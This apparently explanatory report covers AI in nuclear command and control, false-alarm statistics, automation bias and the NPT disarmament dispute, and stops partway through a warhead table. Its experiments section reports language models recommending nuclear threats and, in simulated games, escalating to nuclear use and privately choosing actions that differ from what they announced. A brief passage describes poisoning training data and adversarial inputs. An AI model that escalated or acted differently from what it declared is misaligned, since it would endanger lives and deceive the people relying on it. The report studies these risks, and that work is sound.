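# AI in nuclear command, control and communications: the dispute between disarmament-oriented and nuclear-armed states

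## What is nuclear command and control, and what does the NPT require?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, people, procedures and communication links that warn a state of nuclear attack, support its leader's decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and carry the order to the forces that hold them. Computers have been used in this work since the Cold War. States now disagree about whether, and how far, to allow artificial intelligence (AI) in it. The disagreement follows an older one over disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons hold that disarmament is due now, regardless of security conditions, while nuclear-armed states answer that present conditions do not allow it. The main forum for the disarmament dispute is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970.

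Demands about AI in NC3 vary in scope. The narrowest is that a human must make the decision to launch. A broader demand is for human control over the whole command system, including the warning and analysis that reach a leader before any decision. Some would go further and keep AI out of the system altogether. People often conflate these demands in public debate, although a state can accept the narrowest and reject the others.

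### The parts of an NC3 system

Most of what the public knows about NC3 concerns the United States, which has released more doctrine, testimony and declassified material than any other nuclear power, as Wellerstein (2019) notes in *NC3 Decision Making*. Other states reveal little, and not all of them use the term in the same way. In China it refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). In the United States it covers a whole infrastructure, which some estimates put at 250 separate ground, air and space systems. The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Both figures appear in the Congressional Research Service's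 *Defense Primer* (2026).

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions of nuclear command and control: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (getting the president's orders to the forces) and force management. They are easier to follow in the order they would be used during a missile warning.

The first step is to detect a launch or nuclear explosion. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine, ground radars track the missile later in its flight, and other sensors register nuclear explosions. Real launches can be hard to distinguish from aurora, solar glare and other noise. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of American nuclear forces, addressed this problem in a 2011 instruction that later orders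 may have replaced. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports to get faster warning. Warning of an attack on North America has to meet a much stricter standard because it could have such serious consequences.

In the next stage, assessment, staff compare the satellite data with intelligence and other sensors. They look for agreement between two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, which the military calls dual phenomenology. Automated displays do much of the sorting, but the Department of Defense describes the final assessment as a combination of sensor data and the judgment of one officer, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint U.S.-Canadian command.

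If the threat looks credible, officials bring the president into an emergency conference, where the STRATCOM commander would probably present response options that planners wrote long before. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the process from presidential guidance through target selection to a short list of strikes, which a military aide carries near the president in a briefcase known as the "football". If none of these strikes fits, STRATCOM can put together a small new one fairly quickly, but a new plan for hundreds of weapons would take longer than a crisis allows.

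In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Advisers may object, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) explains. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, though according to the same briefing, consultation and a changed order are more likely than outright refusal. Wellerstein finds that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to leave the choice to a single leader.

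The president then authenticates the order by reading out a code from a card, the "biscuit". The code proves who is speaking but does not unlock any weapon. The Pentagon's command centre converts the decision into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the strike plan, the launch time and the unlocking codes. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes in their own safes. According to Knight-Boyle, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the "votes" of two crews are enough to fire them. Six officers could therefore refuse without stopping the launch, and nobody can recall a missile once it has been fired.

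Planning and force management go on even when there is no crisis. When Russia dismantles a silo, planners remove it from the target list. Crews keep airborne command posts ready to take over from the ground centres, and locks on the weapons guard against unauthorised use.

### One warning, minute by minute

The table shows how these steps would fit together if the United States detected Russian missiles and the president chose to fire before they landed. It follows the schedule in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command.

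| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's plume and sends the data to the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officials notify the president and call in any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
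| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; teams confirm the attack and update the likely targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon formats and sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
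| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

The president has about seven minutes here, though estimates vary. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow less than ten minutes for absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, allows two to three minutes at best. The estimate depends largely on how long one assumes it takes to confirm that an attack is real. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about half the time, leaving less time for every step.

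The order of events matters as much as the total time. The satellites report within a minute, but the radars need about ten, so the president's briefing may begin when only the satellites have detected anything. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before radar evidence was available.

But no rule requires a president to follow this schedule. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that US policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. In Blair's timeline, the submarines fire only after 35 to 40 minutes, when Russian warheads have already begun to land. A leader considering using nuclear weapons first, for instance in a regional war, would not be reacting to a warning of attack and could have hours or days to decide. The schedule is an expert's reconstruction of the hardest case, which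 Cold War planners built the American system around.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

"AI in NC3" can refer to very different kinds of software. The oldest is rule-based automation, in which engineers write the instructions. A simple program might raise an alert whenever an infrared signal stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves like a rocket. The same input always produces the same output, and an inspector can trace the rule that triggered the alert. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer by Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. Expert systems, which apply a stored body of specialist knowledge to new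 cases, are similar, although Mishra and Reiner also use that name for some programs that improve with experience.

Machine-learning systems are trained instead of being given written rules. SIPRI (2024) describes machine learning as algorithms that let computers learn from data to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. A machine-learning classifier sorts its inputs into categories. To build one for early warning, engineers would show it many labelled signals (a missile, a burning gas well, sunlight on cloud) and adjust its internal values until it sorted most of them correctly. It could then give a new signal a label and a score for how well the label fits. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers, which handle complex patterns better but make it harder to explain why a signal got a particular label. Mishra and Reiner count Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines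 data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, among existing uses of machine learning.

Large language models are also deep-learning systems. They are trained on very large bodies of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that can also use other software and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In NC3, language models and agents would mainly support decisions, for example by condensing incoming intelligence for the emergency conference or comparing possible responses. Mishra and Reiner expect military systems made up of several agents to generate and evaluate courses of action in seconds.

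Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of this is already in use. Su and colleagues report that discussion centres on existing and potential uses in strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Mishra and Reiner describe the AI now entering NC3 as narrow, meaning each tool does one bounded task, and add that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they could inspect and predict. Dumbacher, who worked on nuclear policy in the US government, says that most current American upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital equipment and do not necessarily add machine learning. She names planning, the integration of intelligence data and early warning as the likely exceptions. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank in London, finds that the five nuclear powers in the NPT envisage using AI to support human decision-makers.

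### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role come from the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it. A human is *on the loop* when the system can act by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can intervene. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the first term to a 2012 US Department of Defense definition, in which a human operator selects specific targets and authorises the attack on them.

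That definition fits a weapon better than a command system. NC3 involves many actions besides the launch, and the human role can differ at each. A president may be in the loop for the launch while a classifier discards thousands of infrared signals a day that no operator sees. The phrase is therefore clear only when a speaker names the action, which states seldom do. The Arms Control Association notes that states have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations. Su and colleagues observe that each country understands "human control" differently, and that it may mean in the loop, on the loop or some other arrangement.

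### The NPT bargain

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and a later nuclear test cannot change its class.

Under the NPT, non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer the weapons or help others make them. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. In return for the majority's renunciation of nuclear weapons, Article VI commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on "effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race soon and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The parties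 must also negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover other weapons too, with strict international controls.

Article VI does not specify a deadline for disarmament or a number of warheads. It binds "each of the Parties", so non-nuclear-weapon states also have a duty to negotiate in good faith, though only five members have nuclear weapons to give up. The disarmament dispute is mainly about what good faith requires of those five when relations between them are bad.

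Disarmament also differs from risk reduction, a term that recurs in the debate on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) uses the term for measures such as crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, which are less formal than arms control and aim to prevent inadvertent or accidental escalation. A state can adopt all of these measures without giving up any warheads. The NPT contains no provision on command systems, and its members receive proposals about AI through their periodic reviews of the treaty.

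### Review Conferences and the consensus rule

NPT parties meet for a Review Conference every five years, normally for four weeks and after three preparatory meetings in the preceding years. Three main committees divide the work among disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the president of the conference combines their reports into a draft final document. The draft reviews how parties have carried out the treaty and sets out what they should do next.

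Adoption of that document depends on consensus, which means that no state formally objects, even if some do not support the text. Any one party can therefore block the whole document over a single paragraph. IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*, an analysis from an Indian defence research institute, likens this to a veto for each state. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, but parties have never used it for a final document, because the text would do little to bind nuclear-weapon states that had voted against it. Much of the bargaining therefore consists of removing whatever some delegation cannot accept, and a sentence can be cut without a public vote showing who opposed it.

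Three earlier conferences produced the commitments that non-nuclear-weapon states cite most often. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and also agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests and to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. In 2000 they adopted thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a 64-point action plan, in which the nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed that undertaking and agreed to work towards reducing all types of nuclear weapon.

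No review conference has agreed on an outcome since then. The 2015 and 2022 conferences failed to do so (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, 2025), and the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without a consensus document. The treaty's obligations remain in force regardless, and the next conference is due in 2031.

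### The groups of states

The NPT has 191 parties. That count includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, because the parties have never settled its status. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. These four nuclear-armed states fall outside the treaty's two classes, so "nuclear-armed states" means nine countries, while "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five that the treaty recognises. An NPT Review Conference can direct commitments at those five, but India, Israel and Pakistan have no seat there as parties.

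Some non-nuclear-weapon states, known as umbrella states, rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. They include Japan, South Korea, Australia and the 29 NATO members that have no nuclear weapons of their own. Their position is awkward because they share the duty to pursue disarmament while their defence policy depends on the weapons that disarmament would remove.

The largest bloc that presses for disarmament is the Non-Aligned Movement, which dates from 1961 and has about 120 members, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It includes nuclear-armed India, Pakistan and North Korea, but within the NPT its members speak as non-nuclear-weapon states. The far smaller New Agenda Coalition, made up of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, has worked since 1998 to hold the nuclear-weapon states to their disarmament commitments.

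Many of the same governments, frustrated with the pace of disarmament under the NPT, negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) in 2017. It bans the possession of nuclear weapons and has been in force since January 2021. More than 70 states are parties, including four members of the New Agenda Coalition: Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined.

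## How could AI change the risk of nuclear use?

AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear use, depending on the task it performs and how much people rely on the result. A classifier that correctly dismisses a false alarm makes a mistaken launch less likely, but officers who trust the classifier too much could believe it when it wrongly reports an attack. The net effect is hard to judge because governments disclose little about the software they already use.

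### Public evidence from the United States, Russia and China

American commanders' public statements about AI in their work mostly describe aims. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, as saying in October 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage" and help to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. He also wanted a human decision in the loop. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, as saying that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". Neither remark shows that machine learning already assesses missile warnings.

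Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite the Department of Defense's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. AI appears mainly in the part of the strategy called "make sense", where it would sort and analyse incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the programme. This suggests that AI-processed data will reach people who work on nuclear warning and planning, but Fujimoto and Benz do not identify a tool that already delivers such data to them.

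For Russia and China the evidence is thinner. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), director Daryl Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. He names no Russian or Chinese system, so the claim remains an inference for those two countries. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) notes that Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. However, that is autonomy in a weapon, not in the system that warns of attack or carries orders. According to The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, the SIPRI Yearbook for 2026 describes AI's role in nuclear command as probably confined to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, with growing uncertainty about what comes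 next.

Discussions of automated launch often cite Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in the mid-1980s and that Western writers call the "dead hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. By the best-known accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff. If it found both, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats the system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Perimeter shows what one government was once willing to build, but it followed fixed rules and predates modern machine learning,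 so it is not evidence about AI in Russian NC3 today.

### False alarms and misread warnings

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. A training scenario was running by mistake on NORAD's live computer system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and the alert ended within minutes. In June 1980 the screens again showed missiles, in numbers that kept changing. A faulty chip worth less than a dollar was putting stray digits into messages where zeros belonged. Bomber crews had started their engines before officers established that there was no attack.

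The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, did not report the alert as an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high cloud. SIPRI cites the case as evidence that human judgment has sometimes prevented a catastrophic miscalculation, and argues that AI, at least for now, cannot doubt in this way.

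These three failures would have needed different remedies. A better infrared classifier might have recognised the reflected sunlight in 1983. It would not have helped in 1979 or 1980, when the sensors were working and the fault lay in computers further along the chain. Software that continuously compared the warning display with the raw sensor data could have caught both American errors, which is a real argument for more automation. The argument against it is that every added program is another place where such an error can start.

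Nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so engineers must use simulations to train machine-learning classifiers to recognize one. An unfamiliar missile, or a familiar one in unusual weather, may fall outside the training data, and the classifier can then give a wrong label with a high confidence score. SIPRI calls this brittleness. Because deep-learning systems are opaque, officers may be unable to find out within a few minutes why the system produced that label.

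A state can also misread a situation when every detection is correct. It may see real bombers take off and have to decide whether they are preparing to attack or dispersing for safety. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, where the answer follows from the data, from mysteries, which depend on what someone intends. AI does well at predicting where a ballistic missile will land because physics determines the answer. Predicting whether a rival government intends to carry out a threat is much harder, and a model would have few comparable cases to learn from.

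### How much can a better classifier help?

A simple calculation makes the dispute over warning clearer. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that a real attack occurs on one day in a million, that the warning system detects a real attack 99% of the time, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, about 2,700 years, one would expect one real attack and 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is therefore

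0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

If a better classifier cuts false alarms tenfold, to 10 over the same period, the chance that an alarm is real rises to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 10), or about 9%. Improving detection from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the result, because real attacks are so rare that most alarms would still be false. The table adds three variations.

| Assumption | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
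|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | about 1% |
| False alarms cut tenfold | 10 | about 9% |
| Starting case in a severe crisis, with an attack on one day in 1,000 | 100 | about 91% |
| Alarm needs two sensors whose errors are unrelated | 0.01 | about 99% |
| Alarm needs two sensors, but 1 in 100 false alarms appears on both | 1 | about 50% |

Supporters of AI in early warning can cite the second row, where the better classifier reduces false alarms from about one every 27 years to one every 270. Each false alarm avoided means one less occasion when a leader must decide whether to fire. Critics can respond that ten of every eleven alarms are still false, so a leader who fired on the improved warning alone would very likely start a war by mistake.

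The number of mistaken launches equals the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that a leader acts on one. If a classifier cut false alarms tenfold, but leaders became ten times as willing to act on an alarm because they trusted the classifier, the number of mistaken launches would stay the same. Some increase in trust would be justified because the alarms would be more reliable, but leaders would need to avoid trusting them too much.

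The crisis row poses a problem for both sides. The classifier is as accurate as in the starting case, but the same alarm has gone from almost certainly false to probably real only because someone judged an attack to be more likely. That judgment is political, and if it is wrong, improving the sensor will not correct it. An AI summary that overstates an adversary's hostility could therefore do harm without affecting the missile warning system.

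The last two rows concern dual phenomenology, the cross-check between infrared and radar. Requiring a second, independent sensor raises the chance that an alarm is genuine far more than improving the classifier does. But this benefit depends on the sensors' errors being unrelated. If even one false alarm in a hundred shows up on both sensors, the chance that a joint alarm is genuine falls from 99% to about half. A single AI program that merged infrared and radar data could cause such shared errors, as could two classifiers trained on the same simulated attacks.

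### More time for leaders, or less?

In Blair's schedule, the president has roughly seven minutes to deliberate. If faster software saved two minutes in assessing the satellite data and preparing the briefing, the president could have nine. The software could not make the ground radars detect a missile sooner, because the missile must first rise high enough for the radar beam to reach it, so the extra time would still run out before much more information was available. But two minutes is a large addition to seven, and officials could use it to reach another adviser or wait for the radar report.

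Even if AI saves leaders minutes inside the warning system, it could take away days of decision time outside it. Kimball worries that AI-enabled warfare in general will shorten the time available for meaningful judgment. SIPRI makes a similar argument about the conventional fighting that would probably precede any nuclear crisis. If one side's software finds targets and proposes strikes within seconds, the other side has a reason to speed up its own decisions, and both may reach the nuclear threshold having had little chance to ask what the opponent intended.

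AI poses the greatest danger where nuclear forces are ready to launch immediately. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep weapons on high alert and can launch on warning. France has no launch-on-warning policy or capability. China and India have no-first-use policies and typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would have more time to correct a mistaken assessment.

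More resilient communications could help leaders wait before deciding to launch. Routing software can look for a path around a jammed or destroyed link, and monitoring software can flag a failing component before a crisis exposes it. A president who is confident that submarines will still receive orders after an attack has less reason to fire land-based missiles before they are destroyed. This seems to me the least controversial of the claimed benefits, because the software would carry or protect messages without interpreting them. The case for this benefit has so far relied more on engineering reasoning than on published trials.

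### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without proper scrutiny. It matters for every proposal that relies on a human in the loop, because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen is only formally in control. SIPRI divides decision-support software into descriptive tools, which organise data, predictive tools, which estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive tools, which recommend an action. Prescriptive tools carry the obvious risk, but descriptive tools can also steer a decision through what they put at the top of a summary or how they phrase a doubtful report. Kimball adds that commanders under pressure may receive a list of algorithm-generated responses that leaves out more creative ones.

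Understanding how a system works only partly protects users against its errors. SIPRI notes that even a user who fully understands the system's logic may have too little time, or too much data, to check a result. In 2003, for example, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, after the system classified the aircraft as missiles. Patriot crews had a role in both engagements but did not prevent the errors.

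Experiments with people have produced more mixed results. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from either a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests training could help, but the participants were members of the public, and the stakes were nothing like those of a nuclear warning.

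Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Their survey experiments, as summarised in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), indicate that it may, because it reduces human control. If so, a government could have a reason to automate even if it recognised the danger. However, the experiments examined how people perceive an opponent's threat and did not measure whether officers defer to a warning system.

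Fear, fatigue and wishful thinking impair leaders' judgment in a crisis, and Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI might be less prone to some of these. But it might also miss things that people grasp intuitively, or reproduce its designers' biases. A second opinion from software is useful if its errors differ from those of the staff, but less so if officers stop forming their own opinion first.

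### Hacking and corrupted data

An attacker could corrupt an AI system during development by adding false or mislabelled examples to its training data, which could teach a classifier to ignore a particular kind of missile or to raise an alarm at something harmless. Once the system is in use, an attacker might craft an input that looks ordinary to a person but that the system mislabels. SIPRI classes both as attacks on a system's integrity. It also describes attacks on confidentiality, which extract sensitive information such as the location of key facilities, and attacks on availability, which slow a system down or disable it when officers need it.

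Corrupted information may be worse than none, because operators who see a blank screen know something is wrong and turn to other sources, but they may not notice when plausible data is false. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks, in which case both governments might expect to win.

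Discovering a cyber intrusion can be dangerous too. An intruder found in a satellite network during a crisis may only be collecting intelligence, but could use the same access to blind the network just before an attack. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker might mean to target only the conventional forces, but the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

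AI can also strengthen defences by spotting unusual network traffic or finding flaws before an attacker does. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but warn that AI is also a potent tool for attackers. Which side gains more will depend partly on how quickly each can act. Military networks tend to change slowly because engineers must test every update, which favours an attacker who has found a new flaw.

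### Conventional strikes that threaten nuclear forces

The last mechanism can operate even if a state keeps AI out of NC3 entirely. AI can combine satellite images, radio signals and other data to help locate mobile missile launchers, command posts and perhaps submarines, which precise conventional weapons can then attack. Strategists call attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces *counterforce*. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate after such an attack (its *second-strike capability*) may disperse its weapons, delegate authority to use them or, at the extreme, fire first.

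An attacker could raise the risk of nuclear use without intending to, because many systems serve both conventional and nuclear purposes, which SIPRI calls entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either type of warhead. A strike on such a system for conventional reasons may look like the start of a nuclear campaign.

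States have already carried out attacks of roughly this kind. SIPRI reports that Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised 2024 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to nuclear use, although Russia has not responded to these strikes with nuclear weapons. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he gives no details. These cases show that states will take the risk, but not how close anyone came to a nuclear response.

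Analysts also disagree about how much AI will improve counterforce. Even with excellent data, an attacker would have to destroy hardened silos, several airbases and submarines at sea at almost the same time. SIPRI therefore expects the larger and more varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term, but sees more danger for smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. It adds that China is probably building up its nuclear arsenal partly because it is concerned about advanced American conventional weapons. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat the search for hidden forces even if AI became far more capable than people. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to fire.

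### Experiments with language models

Researchers cannot observe AI in a real nuclear crisis, so several have tested language models in simulated ones. The first prominent results came in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame in which all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as nuclear use. Another experiment that year found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Developers have long since replaced those models, and the experiments had simpler designs than those of the two main studies of 2026.

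*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2, on multiple-choice questions. International-relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses in total.

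In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Nearly all of these answers recommended nuclear threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

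The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some disagreement was expected because the models ran at a setting that allows random variation in their output. Even so, it would be a serious defect for an officer seeking advice if repeating a question could add or remove a nuclear threat. Consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose nuclear use most often.

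The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because the countries' doctrines differ and some threaten early nuclear use. Sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as an option had a smaller effect, increasing the nuclear share for three of the eight models by at most 8 percentage points.

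Payne, a specialist in strategy at King's College London, let models play against each other instead. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Players could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

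At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne told Axios that the models are "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

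Deadlines seemed to strongly affect nuclear use. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other models. In games with a fixed end, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold every time and won 75% of its matches. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look far safer than it proved to be. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

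### What can a simulated game show about real NC3?

The two 2026 studies got very different results from the same model. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts a game if it includes a nuclear strike on any of its many turns, while the benchmark counts each answer separately. Differences in study design probably explain much of the rest.

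Payne's rules reward escalation. On each turn, the side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a player who gains enough territory wins. A model that escalates may therefore simply be playing well. The rules also include accidents, which affect 5–15% of nuclear-level actions and always move them up the escalation ladder, by one to three steps. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into the maximum one, and in the third, Gemini chose it deliberately. With 21 games, a few such events can change the percentages considerably, and Payne cautions that the sample is too small for statistical confidence in every finding.

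The benchmark has the opposite limitation, because its questions allow no negotiation, consultation with allies or requests for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models picked it 19% of the time, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. The benchmark also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether experts would have made fewer nuclear threats or agreed with one another more often.

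Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating games between models as wargames. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, and that a game without people yields data only about the models. They also suggest that the escalation comes from the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would not make the behaviour harmless, because a tool that drafted options for a real crisis would have learned from much the same texts.

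The larger difference is in the model's role. Payne's models act as heads of state, which, as he notes, nobody proposes. In NC3, a language model would more probably support people who then decide. The benchmark's recommendations are closer to that role, but an installed system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say it would need separate testing. They also call for expert answers to the same scenarios and for studies of people working with the models. One useful trial would give experienced officers the same ambiguous warning, provide only some of them with an AI summary, and plant errors in some of the summaries. Counting how many errors the officers caught, and how long they took, would measure automation bias far more directly than a contest between two language models.

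## Why do the two groups disagree about disarmament?

Both groups agree that a mistaken nuclear launch would be a catastrophe. Disarmament-oriented states conclude that states must start eliminating nuclear weapons now, while nuclear-armed states believe they must keep their weapons safe and credible until the world is secure enough to give them up. Much of what a government wants for AI in NC3 follows from which conclusion it holds.

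### The arsenals

SIPRI estimated that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. About 9,600 were in military stockpiles and available for use. The rest were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 5,459 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,177 |
| China | 600 | 600 |
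| France | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 180 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
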